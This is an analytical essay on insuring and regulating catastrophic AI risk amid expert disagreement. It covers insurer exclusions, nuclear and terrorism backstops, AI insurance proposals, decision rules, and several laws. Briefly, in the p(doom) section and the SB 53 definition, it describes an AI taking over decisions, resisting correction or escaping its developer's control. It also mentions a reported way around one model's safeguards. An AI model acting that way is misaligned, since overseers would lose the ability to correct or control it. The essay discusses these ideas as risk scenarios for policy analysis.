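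Insurers' stated reasons aren't always their real ones, so it helps to look at what the exclusions remove. An insurer that feared a catastrophe would want to keep covering small claims, which bring in premiums, and cap its total payout for any one event. CG 40 48 does roughly the opposite, excluding libel and similar claims, which are numerous and usually modest, while leaving deaths and physical destruction covered. An insurer that chose this form was probably worried about lawsuits. The broader CG 40 47 is compatible with either motive.

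The timing also fits lawsuits better than forecasters' disagreement as an explanation for the exclusions. Forecasters were already far apart in 2022, but ISO introduced its exclusions in 2025. The number of new US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 137% in a year, according to Testudo figures cited by CSIS, and the cumulative total at the end of 2025 was almost eleven times that of 2021. Testudo sells insurance against such lawsuits and gains from alarm about them. The timing also can't prove much, because nearly everything to do with AI grew quickly in those years.

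If forecasters all put the chance of a $100 billion AI event at 0.2% a year, an insurer could calculate an expected loss of $200 million a year worldwide. That agreement would satisfy one of Berliner's criteria and might make a premium easier to set. But the insurer still couldn't pay for the event, see how its customers use AI or tell which of them are reckless.

The uncertainty driving insurers' retreat is mostly about how often everyday AI claims will occur and what they will cost. Insurers lack figures for both, rather than having precise figures that conflict. In the terms of the pricing experiments, this is closer to imprecise ambiguity than to conflict ambiguity. Similarly, the reinsurers Kunreuther's team interviewed were put off more by missing information than by disagreement.

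Expert disagreement could still matter for shared failures, because whether an insurer needs any capital for them can depend on which adviser it chooses. A reinsurer has to judge whether that capital is needed when deciding how much AI business to accept. But Kalinich's stated worry is the size of such a loss, which would be the same if everyone agreed on its probability.

### Prudent reserve or withdrawal

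Excluding AI losses can be a sensible way to protect an insurer's capital. A general liability insurer that never charged for AI losses has no premiums to pay them with, so the money for a large AI claim would come out of the reserves that protect its other customers. Lloyd's rule on cyber cover encouraged insurers to exclude cyber losses and then sell cover for them at a proper price.

Some companies seem to be excluding AI losses from some policies while covering them in others. CSIS lists Tokio Marine among the groups that have filed for exclusions, and Leung and colleagues list one of its businesses, Tokio Marine Kiln, among the insurers that cover AI-related intellectual property disputes. Leung and colleagues conclude that the market is sorting AI risks by type, with some moving into specialist policies and others being dropped from older ones. On this reading, a customer who loses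 cover in one policy can buy it in another.

CSIS sees insurers withdrawing from AI risk. Specialist policies stop at $25 million to $50 million, and insurers are removing AI from standard policies much faster than specialists can replace the cover. If replacing it takes 20 years, as it did to develop cyber cover, the gap would last until the mid-2040s. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers have similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A clinic that pays $20,000 a year for an AI model and faces a $2 million lawsuit over the model's advice could recover 1% of that from the developer. If the clinic's own insurer has excluded AI, the clinic must pay the rest itself or go bankrupt, which would leave the patient uncompensated.

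Excluding AI losses can also prolong the lack of knowledge that justified the exclusion. Insurers learn what a risk costs by paying claims, and those that exclude AI receive few AI claims. They can follow public lawsuits, but most claims end in private settlements. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents partly for this reason, and Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require insurers to collect standardised data.

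Neither prudence nor freezing describes every insurer's response. Adding the CG 40 48 exclusion while offering separate cover for libel looks prudent. So does AIG's decision to obtain permission for an exclusion and hold it in reserve, at least while the premiums on its existing policies account for AI losses. An exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, with no replacement cover, is much harder to defend, because it removes cover for harmless uses along with dangerous ones and gives customers no reason to become safer. An insurer accused of freezing for using such a clause could respond by offering to drop it for customers whose AI systems pass an independent audit.

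## Mandatory insurance and government backstops

A government can require companies to buy insurance they don't want. If insurers don't want to sell the cover, it can also offer a backstop, a promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear. Both problems arise with severe AI harm. A developer with $10 billion in assets has little financial reason to insure against a $100 billion claim, because a $10 billion claim would already bankrupt it. Insurers offer limits of tens of millions of dollars.

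The US Congress faced similar problems with nuclear reactors in 1957 and terrorism in 2002. The nuclear case is closer to AI because experts argued for decades about the probability of a meltdown.

### Nuclear reactors

In the 1950s, US utilities largely refused to build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance, and insurers had no accident record on which to base their prices. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme, polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

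Later estimates widened the disagreement. In the 1960s one contractor, working from very little operating data, could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. If all these figures referred to the $7 billion accident, the expected annual loss per reactor would be $7,000 using the 1957 figure, up to $14 million using the contractor's, and at most $70 using the other estimate. The commission's staff called the 1960s estimates useless, and the commission did not publish them.

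Insurers had already decided by then how much cover to offer. By pooling their money, they could offer reactor operators $60 million, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*, which was less than 1% of the $7 billion in Brookhaven's worst case. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, list four obstacles that insurers faced, which were the size of a possible catastrophe, the lack of credible predictions, the small number of reactors and the low total of premiums. Only the lack of credible predictions has to do with disputed probabilities. Even if experts had agreed that the probability was one in a million, insurers would not have had enough money to cover the worst case.

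The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy private insurance, added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with "retrospective premiums", which the owners of all large reactors pay in equal shares, up to a limit, if the damage from an accident exceeds the private policy. In November 1982, when the eightieth large reactor was licensed, the private policy and the premiums together passed $560 million, and government cover ended for large reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current sums.

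| Who pays for an accident | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $60 million | $500 million per site |
| All large reactors' owners | nothing | up to $166 million for each of 95 reactors |
| Federal government | up to $500 million | nothing guaranteed |
| Total | $560 million | about $16.3 billion |

Retrospective premiums avoid the dispute about probability because reactor owners pay after an accident. An owner who puts the odds of an accident at one in a million can join the same scheme as an owner who puts them at one in 500, though the second will worry more. Each owner also has a reason to care how carefully the others run their reactors.

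The scheme has gaps. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take about seven years. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for damage above the cap, and the law names no source of money. The Congressional Research Service puts damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, at more than $90 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues put the accident's damages above $200 billion. The cap for a similar accident at one US site would be $47.8 billion.

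No US nuclear accident has drawn on the upper layer of insurance. The worst so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, well below the $160 million of private insurance that operators then had to carry.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites a 1981 study which found that insurers' premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's 1975 study had estimated once in 20,000 years. Reviewers of the government study could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, according to the University of Victoria's *Reports Summary Wash 1400*. A 1992 analysis of actual events found that the insurers' figure was closer.

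That is some evidence that insurers can price AI, but it is weaker than it looks. A premium also covers capital and any margin the insurer adds for uncertainty, so the insurers may have expected fewer than one accident per 400 years. They may also have raised their prices because of Three Mile Island, which happened two years before the 1981 study.

The backstop clearly helped keep nuclear insurance available, since insurers have offered it without interruption for more than 60 years. But it did not lead them to take on much more risk. Trout notes that, after inflation, their maximum cover is not substantially higher than in 1957. Nearly all of the growth in total cover came from the reactor owners.

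### Terrorism

Before September 2001, US insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies and charged nothing extra for it. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, more than any earlier event had cost insurers. Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism or raised its price steeply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Many bank loans required insurance that borrowers could no longer buy, which halted large construction projects and grounded aircraft.

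Insurers had barely considered an attack on that scale, and afterwards they had depleted capital and no estimate they trusted. Conflicting forecasts did not cause the withdrawal of cover. For AI, by contrast, forecasters have already published many estimates, but insurers with silent AI cover might still repeat the pattern of giving cover for free and then suddenly withdrawing it.

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, 14 months after the September 11 attacks. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who may decline it. If the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism, the government shares the insurers' losses. Under terms set in 2019, each insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business covered, and the government pays 80% of the rest. The government pays only if the industry's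 losses exceed $200 million in a year, and the programme does not cover losses above $100 billion.

An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total. The government would pay the other $400 million.

The promise brought insurers back, and firms began selling models of terrorism risk. Underwriters told Trout that they find the models very uncertain but better than nothing. The government charges no premium in advance, but it can later recover some of its payments through surcharges on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. They and CSIS prefer the nuclear model for AI.

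### What the AI proposals would require

The four main proposals differ most on what the government would charge. Cristian Trout co-wrote or wrote three of them, the first as an independent researcher, and now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort, while the later designs would use private money first.

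| Proposal | Who must take part | Private money | Who pays above it | Government's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, 2024 | Developers above a computing threshold | None in this scheme | Government | A charge per training run, based on an expert survey |
| Trout, 2025 | The few most advanced developers | Policies of about $2 billion or more | Left open | None proposed |
| CSIS, 2026 | Left open | About $500 million, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions | Government | Left open |
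| Trout and colleagues, 2026 | Left open, probably developers through their own insurer | Insurers, an industry fund and catastrophe bonds | Government | Possibly premiums, plus security and disclosure rules |

The 2024 proposal is the only one that explains how to turn experts' opinions into a fee. An agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. It would then survey experts, including the developers, on questions such as how likely a model is to cause a disaster given the amount of computing used to train it, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. Larger training runs would carry higher fees.

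Trout would encourage honest answers with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what the others will say, and the method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If respondents predict that 15% of them will put a disaster's probability above 1%, and 30% do, everyone who gave that answer scores ln(30/15), or 0.69, while those who answered "below 1%" score ln(70/85), or −0.19. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others realise, so answering honestly usually gives them the best expected score, provided that most others are honest too.

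Developers would still gain from understating the risk, so Trout suggests leaving each developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee. Understating the risk would then lower only its rivals' fees. A developer might be tempted to exaggerate the risk instead, which is one reason Trout wants independent experts to outnumber developers by a wide margin.

The method deals with dishonesty, but honest experts also disagree. The two groups' estimates in 2023 still differed by a factor of 160 after eight weeks of discussion, and nobody has suggested that either group was lying. An agency that received both estimates would still need a rule for combining them, which Trout does not specify.

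Trout's 2025 proposal leaves pricing to insurers and tries to give them reasons to price carefully. It would bar insurers from excluding biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and developers from satisfying the rule with their own captive insurers. Trout argues that a broad rule with limits of about $100 million would produce small policies full of exclusions, and that the largest developers would insure themselves.

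Trout expects the ordinary market to fail for cover much above $500 million. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't form one, it would force insurers to provide the cover jointly. Trout thinks a mutual would be better at preventing accidents, and cheaper because it returns its surplus to its members.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but wait for better data on AI losses before authorising one. Meanwhile, Congress would define in statute which kind of model failure qualifies, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. CSIS fears that insurers and the government would otherwise spend the first decade in court.

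Waiting for data need not mean inaction if someone specifies how much data is enough, but CSIS does not. Everyday claims would help insurers price chatbot errors but would provide little information about a $100 billion disaster. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear liability, without data from any serious accident. After the 2001 attacks, it took 14 months to enact a terrorism insurance law. Passing a statute now that sets out the layers of coverage and takes effect on a stated date or event would avoid that delay.

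### Splitting a $100 billion loss

The layers in this example are based on the proposals. The developer that caused the disaster pays the first $500 million, its insurers pay the next $2 billion, and a pool of all the leading developers pays the next $20 billion. The government pays the rest.

| Layer | Share of a $10 billion loss | Share of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
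| Private insurers | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Industry pool | $7.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Government | nothing | $77.5 billion |

If five developers share the pool equally, each owes $4 billion after the larger disaster. If the developer that caused the disaster is bankrupt, the other four owe $5 billion each. Nuclear power spreads a smaller sum over 95 reactors. Investors might also abandon the whole AI industry after such a disaster, just when the pool has to collect. Trout and colleagues suggest adding catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up all the money in advance. This avoids having to collect after a disaster but makes the bonds expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

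If one expert puts the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster at 0.1% and another at 2%, the government's expected cost, ignoring all other losses, is $77.5 million a year on the first estimate and $1.55 billion on the second. A fee based on the arithmetic mean of the two would be about $814 million a year, and one based on the geometric mean of odds about $350 million. The pool doesn't need a probability estimate because its members pay after the disaster.

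The private insurers' expected loss is between $2 million and $40 million a year, depending on which expert estimate they use. But if they guard against the higher estimate and have no other business to spread the risk over, they must hold the full $2 billion in capital. At a 10% cost of capital, that adds $200 million a year, so the premium would be between $202 million and $240 million, a difference of less than a fifth even though the experts' estimates differ twentyfold.

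### Would compulsory cover produce a useful price?

Both sides could sign a contract at a premium of around 11% of the limit, but that premium would be almost useless as an estimate of danger because nearly all of it pays for capital. Insurers seem to have roughly this price in mind. Those Trout spoke to suggested 6% to 10% of the limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars.

Trout's case for compulsory insurance doesn't depend on accurate premiums. A developer racing its competitors can easily ignore a disaster that may be years away, and a premium makes it pay something for that risk now. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study of cyber insurance found that insurers did little to make customers safer, doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout largely accepts this and expects insurers to fall back on rough measures such as a company's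 size and the industries it sells to. Charging by size would still make expansion more expensive, and Trout thinks competition is pushing developers to expand too fast.

But a charge based only on size gives a developer no reason to be more careful. Trout made the same complaint in 2024 about the nuclear programme's government fees, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so could be lowered only by building a smaller plant. A fee per training run could have the same weakness if it depended almost entirely on computing power.

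Insurers can also influence customers even when they misprice the risk. Cyber insurers often refuse cover to companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges poorly rated ones more. Its ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's safety reports.

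Trout reviews studies suggesting that pollution insurance makes companies more careful about catastrophes such as leaking storage tanks, but sometimes less careful about small, frequent spills. This supports requiring insurance only for catastrophes.

AI systems are harder for insurers to inspect than nuclear reactors. A reactor is likely to be much the same a year after an inspection, but AI agents change within months, so an insurer's inspection could be out of date before the policy expires. Most of the people who understand the systems work for the developers. Trout hopes a mutual insurer could borrow the developers' engineers, as the nuclear industry does, but they would be judging their own employers or their employers' rivals.

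A single insurer for the whole industry would solve one problem of competitive insurance markets, where an insurer that pays to make its customers safer can lose them to a rival with lower premiums. But it might also save money by keeping the industry's safety standards low, because under negligence law a company owes damages only if it took less care than it should have, and courts often judge that by what the rest of the industry does. Trout's remedy is strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Without that change, compulsory insurance could discourage the safety research it is supposed to fund.

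According to CSIS, insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a market for AI cover to develop without government help, as one did for cyber risk. They may be right about everyday claims, some of which existing policies already pay. But a market for everyday claims would be little evidence about a $100 billion loss, which neither a specialist market nor a $2 billion insurance requirement could cover.

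On balance, compulsory cover looks more useful for the conditions insurers attach to it than for its price, though Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts apply to those conditions too. The cyber record is a better guide than the nuclear record if insurers compete for customers, but the reverse is true if one specialist insurer covers a handful of developers under strict liability. Legislators can choose between those arrangements when they write the requirement.

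### What a free backstop hides

A government that charges for a backstop has to choose a probability of catastrophe to set the fee. Providing the backstop for free avoids that choice, which hides the experts' disagreement without resolving it. In the $100 billion example, developers would receive a guarantee worth between $77.5 million and $1.55 billion a year and pay nothing. That price would be fair only if the chance of disaster were zero, so a free backstop is a form of discounting, even if the legislators who voted for it were worried about AI.

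CSIS argues that its backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right, because it would never pay out. The government would spend nothing on claims in that case, but the promise could still lead developers to take more risks and let them attract investors more cheaply than if they had to buy the same protection. Critics of Price-Anderson similarly object that its liability cap is an unjustified subsidy. Supporters reply that the law guarantees victims a source of compensation that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or might provide more slowly.

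Even without a formal backstop, taxpayers subsidize AI developers by in effect insuring them for free. Trout and colleagues point out that governments can't credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help. In return for a formal backstop, the government could at least demand security measures and disclosure. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models.

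Congress could also publish the estimate behind its fee, the rule it used to pool the experts' estimates, and the fee that each side's estimate would have produced. Even if it chose the lowest estimate and charged developers a combined $77.5 million a year, voters could see which expert's estimate it had used and ask why.

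## Writing safety rules while experts disagree

A legislature writing a safety rule, unlike a government setting the fee for a backstop, only has to decide whether the rule is worth its cost. It can often do that without deciding which expert to believe.

Suppose a pessimist puts the yearly chance of a $100 billion AI disaster at 4% and an optimist puts it at 0.4%. A proposed rule would cut the chance by a tenth. If the pessimist is right, the expected loss is $4 billion a year and the rule prevents $400 million of that. If the optimist is right, the rule prevents $40 million. A rule that costs $20 million a year is worth having whoever is right, and one that costs $500 million is not worth having in either case. A rule that costs $100 million is worth having only if the pessimist is right.

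The disagreement therefore matters only for rules that cost between $40 million and $400 million a year. A legislator can tell whether a dispute over probability matters to a bill by estimating the bill's cost and how much danger it would remove.

### Criteria for the rules in between

A regulator needs some criterion for deciding whether to adopt a rule that costs between $40 million and $400 million. In the formulas below, V₁(a) is the expected value of option a if the pessimist is right, and V₂(a) is its expected value if the optimist is right. Both are negative because they count disaster losses and the cost of the rule. Without a rule, V₁ is −$4 billion and V₂ is −$400 million.

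Expected value weights each expert by the chance that they are right, and selects the option with the best average:

maximise w₁V₁(a) + w₂V₂(a)

The worst-case criterion, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, judges each option by whichever expert's figures make it look worse:

maximise the smaller of V₁(a) and V₂(a)

Smooth ambiguity aversion, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, takes an average but counts bad outcomes more heavily, using a curve φ that flattens as outcomes improve:

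maximise w₁φ(V₁(a)) + w₂φ(V₂(a))

Least regret compares each option with the one that would have been best had the regulator known who was right, and selects the option with the smallest possible shortfall:

minimise the larger of R₁(a) and R₂(a), where Rᵢ(a) = (best available Vᵢ) − Vᵢ(a)

Unanimity, which the economist Truman Bewley formalised in 1986, changes the existing policy only if every expert's figures favour the change:

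adopt the rule if V₁(rule) > V₁(no rule) and V₂(rule) > V₂(no rule)

| Criterion | Highest yearly cost at which the rule passes |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | $40 million |
| Expected value, equal weights | $220 million |
| Least regret | $220 million |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, equal weights, φ(V) = −V² | $356 million |
| Worst case | $400 million |

A $100 million rule passes on every criterion except unanimity. A $300 million rule passes only if the regulator is averse to ambiguity.

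An interested party could exploit a weakness in each criterion. Expected value depends on the weight given to each expert, and a regulator who gave the pessimist only a one-in-ten chance of being right would pay no more than $76 million. The worst-case criterion, like insurance capital based on the most pessimistic model, depends on the most pessimistic estimate, so adding a third expert who says 20% would raise the highest acceptable cost to $2 billion.

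The least-regret choice depends on which other options are available. With a $300 million rule and no alternative, the regulator could regret adopting it by up to $260 million and rejecting it by up to $100 million, so they reject it. Suppose they could also choose a stricter bill that costs $1 billion and halves the danger. They could then regret doing nothing by up to $1 billion, because the stricter bill's benefits would exceed its cost by that much if the pessimist were right. The $300 million rule, though unchanged, now looks better than no rule because its maximum regret is $900 million.

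The result of requiring unanimity depends on which policy is already in place. A regulator who insists on unanimity will reject the $100 million rule if it is new, because the optimist objects, but will keep it if it is already law, because the pessimist objects to repeal. Legislators who want scientists to agree before they legislate are using this criterion, perhaps without realising it.

The choice of criterion can reverse a policy even when people agree on everything else. Chambers and Melkonyan (2017), in *Ambiguity and the economic rhetoric of climate change*, simulated planners who accepted the same science, the same set of credible probabilities, and the same attitudes to risk and to the future. The worst-case planner tackled climate change immediately, while the unanimity planner preferred business as usual. The choice of criterion changed the results far more than the parameters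 that climate economists usually argue about.

The experts may also disagree about how much the rule would help. Suppose the pessimist thinks advanced AI is so hard to control that the rule would cut the danger by only 1%, while the optimist thinks it would cut it by half. The rule then saves $40 million a year on the pessimist's figures and $200 million on the optimist's, so the expert more worried about AI has less reason to support it. Legislators holding hearings on AI bills should therefore ask experts how much a particular rule would help, as well as how likely a disaster is.

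### When the loss could be everyone

The same arithmetic gives very large figures when the disaster is human extinction. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, through reduced economic activity. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

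Jones then asks how much a country should spend if money can reduce the danger but not remove it. The remaining risk is

d × [(1 − m) + m × (1 − h)^(T × s)]

where d is the risk with no spending, m is the share of it that spending could ever remove, h is the fraction of that share that one full year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives and s is the share of GDP spent each year. In the baseline case, d is 1%, m and h are both one half, and T is ten years. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

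| Risk with no spending | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

These figures count only people alive today. Giving weight to one future generation raises the baseline answer from 15.8% to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't use arguments that rest on the value of the far future, because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

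Spending falls to zero below a certain level of risk, because the first dollar would do more good if people consumed it. With the baseline values in Jones's formula, that level is about 0.24%. The sceptics' estimate in the 2023 project was 0.12%, so a planner who believed them would spend nothing, while one who believed the concerned group's 20% would spend about 46% of GDP. The comparison is rough, since those estimates run to 2100 and Jones assumes the danger arrives within about a decade.

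A planner who thought each group equally likely to be right would have to choose how much to spend before finding out which was. In Jones's model the benefit of spending is proportional to the initial risk, so the planner should use the arithmetic mean of the two risk estimates, about 10%, and spend roughly 40% of GDP. Averaging the best spending for each estimate, nothing and 46% of GDP, would give only 23%. Jones's best-known result is also an average of best spending levels. Across 10 million simulations, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2% and the other values also varying, the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of cases. Each simulation assumes a planner who knows the true values, so the 8.1% average isn't a recommendation for one who doesn't.

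The weakest input to Jones's model is probably h, how much danger a given sum removes, which nobody has measured. AI safety research could also hardly absorb several percent of GDP at present. The model is therefore better evidence that governments spend too little than a guide to how much they should spend.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much danger a society should accept in return for the growth that advanced AI might bring. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They split that probability into steps:

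p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that people build AI able to do all economically valuable work better than humans, p₂ is the chance that such an AI then takes over the main decisions, and p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human survival from the start. The last term, p₄, is the chance that its goals begin well but go wrong later and it resists correction. Two experts can give the same total for different reasons. Growiec and Prettner reach about 20% both by setting all four probabilities to one half and by treating the technology as certain but a takeover as fairly unlikely.

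They then compare a future of 1.75% yearly growth without an AI takeover with one of 30% growth after it, and calculate the highest immediate chance of extinction worth accepting. The answer depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, it is as follows:

| θ | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
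|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is above 1, even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount to well-being, so it can't compensate for much risk of losing everything. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which fits most estimates of individual risk aversion, though they admit nobody knows whether those estimates apply to the survival of a species.

In this table, the dispute between 20% and 0.12% affects the decision only when θ is near 1.5. Both estimates are below 45%, so a society with θ at 1 would build the technology either way, and both are far above 0.001%, so a society with θ at 2 would refuse. People who argue about p(doom) may therefore be arguing partly about how much risk is worth taking for wealth, a question on which AI researchers have no special authority.

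Growiec and Prettner overstate one of their results. They write that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on Yann LeCun's estimate of the risk, which they put below 0.01%. But their calculation starts after an AI takeover and assumes a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of later extinction, or about 2% in all. LeCun's figure is so low mainly because it includes the chance that no takeover happens.

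### California's two attempts

No governor or legislature has followed these models. The clearest case of a decision made under expert disagreement comes from California, where the legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It required their developers to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut a model down.

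Governor Gavin Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gave no probability of catastrophe, either his own or anyone else's. Newsom agreed that there was a problem to solve and that the state should not wait for a major disaster before acting. He objected to the bill's design because it regulated models by their size and cost, although small specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading.

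In break-even terms, the governor disputed how much danger the bill would remove and said little about how large the danger was, so a better estimate of p(doom) could not have answered his objection. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained in a statement from California Senate District 11 that Newsom had criticised it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both criticisms can be true, because a rule can burden harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. But Wiener could fairly object that the governor's office had not raised these points while the legislature could still amend the bill.

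Newsom said what would happen after the veto, so it was not a case of freezing. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he asked Fei-Fei Li and other researchers for the analysis and promised to work with the legislature in its next session. California enacted Senate Bill 53 exactly a year after the veto.

The text of the new law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), contains no probability either. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

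- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

This definition is narrower than the question behind the expert panel's estimate of a 62% chance of a disaster by 2050. If an AI system running a power grid made an unintentional error and 60 people died, the event would count as a disaster under the panel's question but probably not under the law.

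Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage these dangers, and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law lets each company define its own thresholds for a dangerous capability. It doesn't forbid a company from releasing a dangerous model, provided the company has followed its framework and told the truth about it.

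Newsom signed SB 53 even though it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as the bill he had vetoed for focusing on the largest models. The biggest change was a lighter burden on developers, because SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Experts had not come closer to agreement in the meantime, so the lower cost is the likelier explanation for its passage. In the earlier example, a law costing $20 million a year is worth having if it cuts the risk by one part in 200 using the pessimist's figures, or by one part in 20 using the optimist's.

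### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, a narrower standard than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours.

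These laws set thresholds with words such as "foreseeable", "material" and "probable" instead of numbers. A disaster with a 4% yearly chance is foreseeable, but few people would call it probable. Courts don't read "probable consequence" as strictly as a statistician would, so it's hard to say how much the difference matters. Legislators could reduce the doubt by defining such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66%.

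The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a probability estimate, because it defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it gives no figure for either. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

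A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but may express the estimate as a score or in words. The estimate therefore comes from the company that wants to sell the model, though it may be better than none, since a regulator can ask how the company reached it and compare it with a rival's.

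| Measure | Harm it addresses | Test of likelihood | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | "Unreasonable risk" | Safeguards and a means of shutdown |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | Disclosure and incident reports |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Unreasonable", with harm a "probable consequence" | Safeguards, disclosure and incident reports |
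| EU AI Act, largest models | Serious effects on health, safety, rights or society | "Reasonably foreseeable" | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |

### The June 2026 directive

The US government restricted two AI models in June 2026 without passing a law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic switched the models off for all customers the same day.

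Accounts of the reason for the directive differ. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor, known software flaws, which it said other companies' models could also find. Reuters, whose report appears in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), saw the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The two accounts are compatible if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it.

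None of these accounts contains a probability. Anthropic's argument would hold at any probability, because restricting one company's models does little good if attackers can do the same things with a rival's. The company had an interest in making that argument, and outsiders could not check it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis, and urged the department to explain what Anthropic had to do to remove the threat.

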